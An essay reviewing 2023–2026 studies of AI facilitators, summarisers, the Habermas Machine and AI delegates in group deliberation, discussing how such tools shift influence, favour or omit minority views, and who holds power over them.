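*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit and a new risk. In the larger of its studies, 225 groups of three discussed how to divide money between charities, and their answers helped determine real donations. Each group had one five-minute discussion without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised, and one with an AI that asked questions when, for example, members agreed too quickly. Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, and many said it included everyone, but the number of messages each person sent was about as unequal as without one. The results may differ from those of Alsobay and colleagues because staying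 silent is harder in a group of three, or because Alsobay and colleagues had told their AI, first of all, to make sure everyone was heard.

The facilitators also affected where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Nobody had told the AI to disfavour that charity. The transcripts suggest that the facilitators often repeated a split that one member had proposed, which made an unusual suggestion look like a natural starting point. Parisi and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, and it covered nine charities, so the result for any one of them needs replicating. But participants would have struggled to notice such an effect, because their groups agreed about as much as before.

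### The Habermas Machine

An organiser can also stop people from dominating a discussion by not holding one. In 2024 a team led by Google DeepMind published tests of the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It writes a statement for a group whose members never talk to one another:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
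2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings.
4. Participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system writes revised statements in the same way, and participants rank those.

If the twelve volunteers had used it for their clause about teenagers, each would have written down a view before seeing the policy officer's draft, and the barrister would have contributed a paragraph like everyone else instead of a six-minute speech.

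The original paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), reports experiments with 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, who were people playing that role for the experiment, and rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56% preferred the AI's statement.

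The AI's statements represented minority views reasonably well. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports no significant difference between the AI's and the humans' statements in how far they included the minority position. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the system's developers, adds that the first statements weighted the minority's opinions roughly in proportion to its size, and that the revised statements gave them more weight. The criticism round evidently helped people who disliked the first draft.

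The same paper identifies weaknesses in steps that participants don't see. The second model may misread people who struggle to express themselves or who don't write in standard English. If it misread the nurse, it would cast her simulated vote for drafts she dislikes, and she could rank only the drafts that survived that vote. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them. The original system also didn't ensure that the first model's drafts covered a range of views.

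The voting rule is a political choice too. The developers of a predecessor tried several rules, from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied person. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for rules that guarantee minorities some influence and let them avoid the statements they most oppose. A sponsor that announces its rule beforehand uses formal power. If an engineer picks the rule while testing the software, participants may never learn that anyone made a choice.

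The experiments involved groups of up to five. Tessler and colleagues worry that with a thousand people, the system would produce bland statements that nobody could check against so many opinions. They propose dividing the thousand into a hundred virtual tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and combining the statements in stages that participants can inspect. This would make errors easier to find. But if one person at every table holds the same unusual view, every table's statement might omit it as a lone opinion, even though a hundred people share it.

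### What summaries leave out

Many public input processes need a summary rather than an agreed statement. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, tested 18 language models on this task. They collected 300 Americans' opinions on each of ten questions, about subjects such as tipping and health care, and had the models summarise them. They then trained another model on ratings from 3,600 people to estimate, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represented each opinion.

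Opinions that software had identified as unusual scored about 0.036 lower than the rest. This gap appeared with all 18 models, and chance doesn't explain it, because the gap was only 0.001 when the researchers picked opinions at random instead. In a separate test with 1,000 opinions about tariffs, people who believed most Americans disagreed with them scored up to 0.08 lower than others. These people often used hesitant phrases such as "I'm not sure", which may have made their opinions easier to overlook. People who hesitate in meetings may therefore be at a disadvantage in writing too.

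A gap of 0.036 equals about 0.3 of a point on the human raters' five-point scale. That is small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with the ratings of 900 other people, which the researchers had kept out of its training. Even a fair summary would give less space to a view that hardly anyone holds. Zhu and colleagues did not test human summarisers, so their results don't show that a human facilitator would do better.

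Their paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings, but the test in its appendix doesn't support this. With two of the models, an opinion's place in the list made no consistent difference to how well the summary represented it. An earlier study, *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024), did find an effect. When researchers sorted texts by the writers' dialect, the summaries favoured whichever group came first. Shuffling the texts produced the fairest summaries and didn't reduce their quality. Order may therefore matter mainly when comments from similar people are grouped together, for example if an organiser pastes in one group's comments after another's.

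AI may also favour some kinds of argument over others. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written feedback on proposed American regulations with comments from the public. Procedural points made up 60% of the AI's claims and 16% of the public's, while claims based on experience almost disappeared from the AI's feedback, at 0.8%. *DOCKET* warns that a summariser with the same bias would give an agency what "the median lawyer would have said". That is plausible, although the study tested how AI writes new comments, not how it summarises existing ones. Such a summariser would keep the barrister's points about a clause more often than the nurse's account of a frightened pupil.

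*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) suggests that AI could turn emotional or personal stories into structured arguments, because deliberative forums often favour formal reasoning. This would help people whom others discount because of how they speak, the problem Young called internal exclusion, but it would leave the forums' preference for formal reasoning unchallenged.

### Agents that argue for people

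AI summaries and mediators mainly save the organiser's time. As *Habermolt* (2026) points out, participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. An AI delegate would interview a person once and then take part in the discussion for her. Delegates could have represented the seven volunteers who left the meeting early and were absent at half past ten.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of this idea. The researchers first ran 1,000 deliberations in which agents wrote rules for governing "swarms" of cooperating AI agents. The agents represented simulated people whose life stories a language model had written. They agreed so readily that every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round. Of the 1,000 texts they produced, 916 required human approval for some actions.

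The researchers therefore switched to dividing a budget among priorities, where one priority can gain only if another loses. On privacy, for example, the four priorities were consent to the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, using less data, and personal ownership of data. Five agents each represented a simulated person and sent one message per round. After every round, another AI, the Policy Writer, proposed a budget.

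To measure influence, the researchers compared the budget that a simulated person wanted beforehand with the group's final budget:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|)

Here p is the share that the person wanted for each priority and g is the share that the group gave it. The half is there because every point taken from one priority goes to another, so the sum counts it twice. The quantity subtracted from 100 is called the total variation distance. Suppose the person and the group had these budgets:

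| Priority | Person wanted | Group chose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 40% | 25% | 15 |
| Limits on surveillance | 30% | 35% | 5 |
| Less data | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Ownership | 10% | 20% | 10 |

The differences add up to 30. Subtracting half of that, 15, from 100 gives a similarity of 85, which means the two budgets allocate 85% of the money the same way.

A high score alone doesn't prove influence, because someone with typical preferences will be close to most groups' budgets anyway. The researchers therefore randomly varied the instruction each simulated person gave her agent, the speaking order and the agent's model. If people who gave one instruction had preferences closer to their group's budget on average, the instruction was the cause.

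The main experiment covered 5,947 deliberations and five models from different companies. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated their person's preferred percentages or spoke later in each round. Those running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. Anthis and colleagues give the sizes of the effects for a second experiment, with 6,000 deliberations in which every agent used a version of Google's Gemini:

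| Change | Effect on similarity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | +0.36 |
| One point less cooperative, on a ten-point scale | +0.34 |
| Stating the person's preferred percentages | +2.45 |
| Demanding more than the person wants | +2.12 |
| Speaking one place later in each round | +0.44 |
| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | +1.28 |
| Arguing more analytically | No significant effect |

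These numbers are sizeable compared with the benefit of having an agent at all, which was 6.2 points. The final budget's similarity to what a represented person wanted averaged 75.0 points, compared with 68.8 for budgets from groups in which she had no agent. Raising an agent's messages from 5 words to 100 would add about 3.4 points, and moving from the most cooperative setting to the least would add about 3.1. With stating percentages included, the total would be roughly 9 points if the effects simply add up. The difference between a good prompt and a bad one could therefore matter more than whether a person was represented.

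Two findings are reassuring. Exaggerated demands worked less well than honest numbers in the main experiment and no better in the second. Agents that made simple emotional appeals did about as well as those that argued step by step, so these discussions showed no sign of the penalty for impassioned speech that Sanders and Young described.

Some of the results may depend on the Policy Writer's instructions, which were to make "real changes" in each new draft, usually moving at least one priority by ten points or more, unless the group clearly favoured the current budget. That probably rewarded agents that kept pressing for more. The researchers didn't vary this instruction, so the size of its effect is unknown. They also measured influence only over budgets, and a written constitution gives an agent other ways to gain an advantage, such as proposing a vague phrase that everyone accepts.

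### One person among four agents

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 Americans, with quotas for age, sex, race and politics. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on randomly chosen topics:

- In direct discussion, the participant wrote messages in a group with four AI agents playing invented people.
- With a delegate, an agent interviewed the participant and then joined the discussion in the participant's place.
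- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant, read four invented interviews and wrote the budget alone.

Participants' average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 with direct discussion, 6.9 with the delegate and 6.1 with the single AI. They rated the single AI as the least fair, with no significant difference between the other two. According to the paper's summary, delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, based on a questionnaire after each process. The figure was about 58% when participants compared all three at the end, and about 40% in ratings given during the processes.

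These ratings can't show whether delegates reduce informal power, because no participant met another human. Nobody in the direct discussion could defer to a barrister or side with a friend. The popularity of the direct discussion is also weak evidence about meetings between people, and one participant found it hard to keep up with "the AI bots". Participants split evenly when asked to compare a delegate with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried.

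Their reactions do suggest how people would use delegates. The researchers randomly made some agents less cooperative, and participants with those agents preferred delegation more strongly than other participants did. One participant complained that an agent had been "steamrolled". If pushy agents please their owners and win more of the budget, people will probably ask for them. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation of this kind.

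### Which advantages survive

AI can remove much of the advantage people gain by talking a lot. Collecting written opinions privately removes the most, and fixed turns remove some. When AI delegates speak for participants, the advantage returns as longer messages, but software can enforce a word limit and shuffle the speaking order more reliably than a hesitant human chair can interrupt a practised speaker. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving agents a limited number of turns, but nobody has tested this yet.

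AI makes it easier to write fluently. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which one person in a political argument received AI suggestions for wording messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and neither changed position on the policy. Used this way, AI can help people express themselves without steering them. But instead of fluency, people need a new skill, which is knowing to tell an AI agent to state percentages and resist compromise. The policy officer is more likely to know this than the nurse, unless the organiser gives everyone the same well-tested instructions.

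Delegates also reduce the advantage of people with free time, since an interview takes a few minutes while a meeting takes all evening. People with money may keep some of their advantage, because an employer, for example, could pay for a stronger model. However, the gap between the Gemini models was small, and a sponsor could remove this advantage by giving everyone the same model. People who send a delegate also lose the chance to hear an argument and change their minds.

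Whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions takes over the facilitator's power, and that power may grow. When a sponsor assigns many human facilitators at random, their biases partly cancel out, but a single model running every group could push all the groups in the same direction. In a process about AI values, the sponsor may also be the model's developer, so participants could be writing rules for a model while that model, or a closely related one, summarises what they said. Google DeepMind staff worked on the Habermas Machine, the charity experiment and the study of delegates, and their company's models performed many of the tasks in these studies.

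The strongest argument for AI facilitation is that outsiders can test it in a way they can't test a person. Nobody can rerun the volunteers' meeting with a different facilitator, but anyone who has the participants' contributions and an AI summariser's instructions can repeat the summary with another company's model, a shuffled order or different wording, and see whether the clause about teenagers changes. Anthis and colleagues could detect effects of a fraction of a point because they ran thousands of deliberations, while the Yale experiment on human moderators had 24 groups. If a sponsor keeps its instructions secret, outsiders can't run these tests. Readers can criticise the Policy Writer's instruction to keep moving the budget only because the researchers published it.
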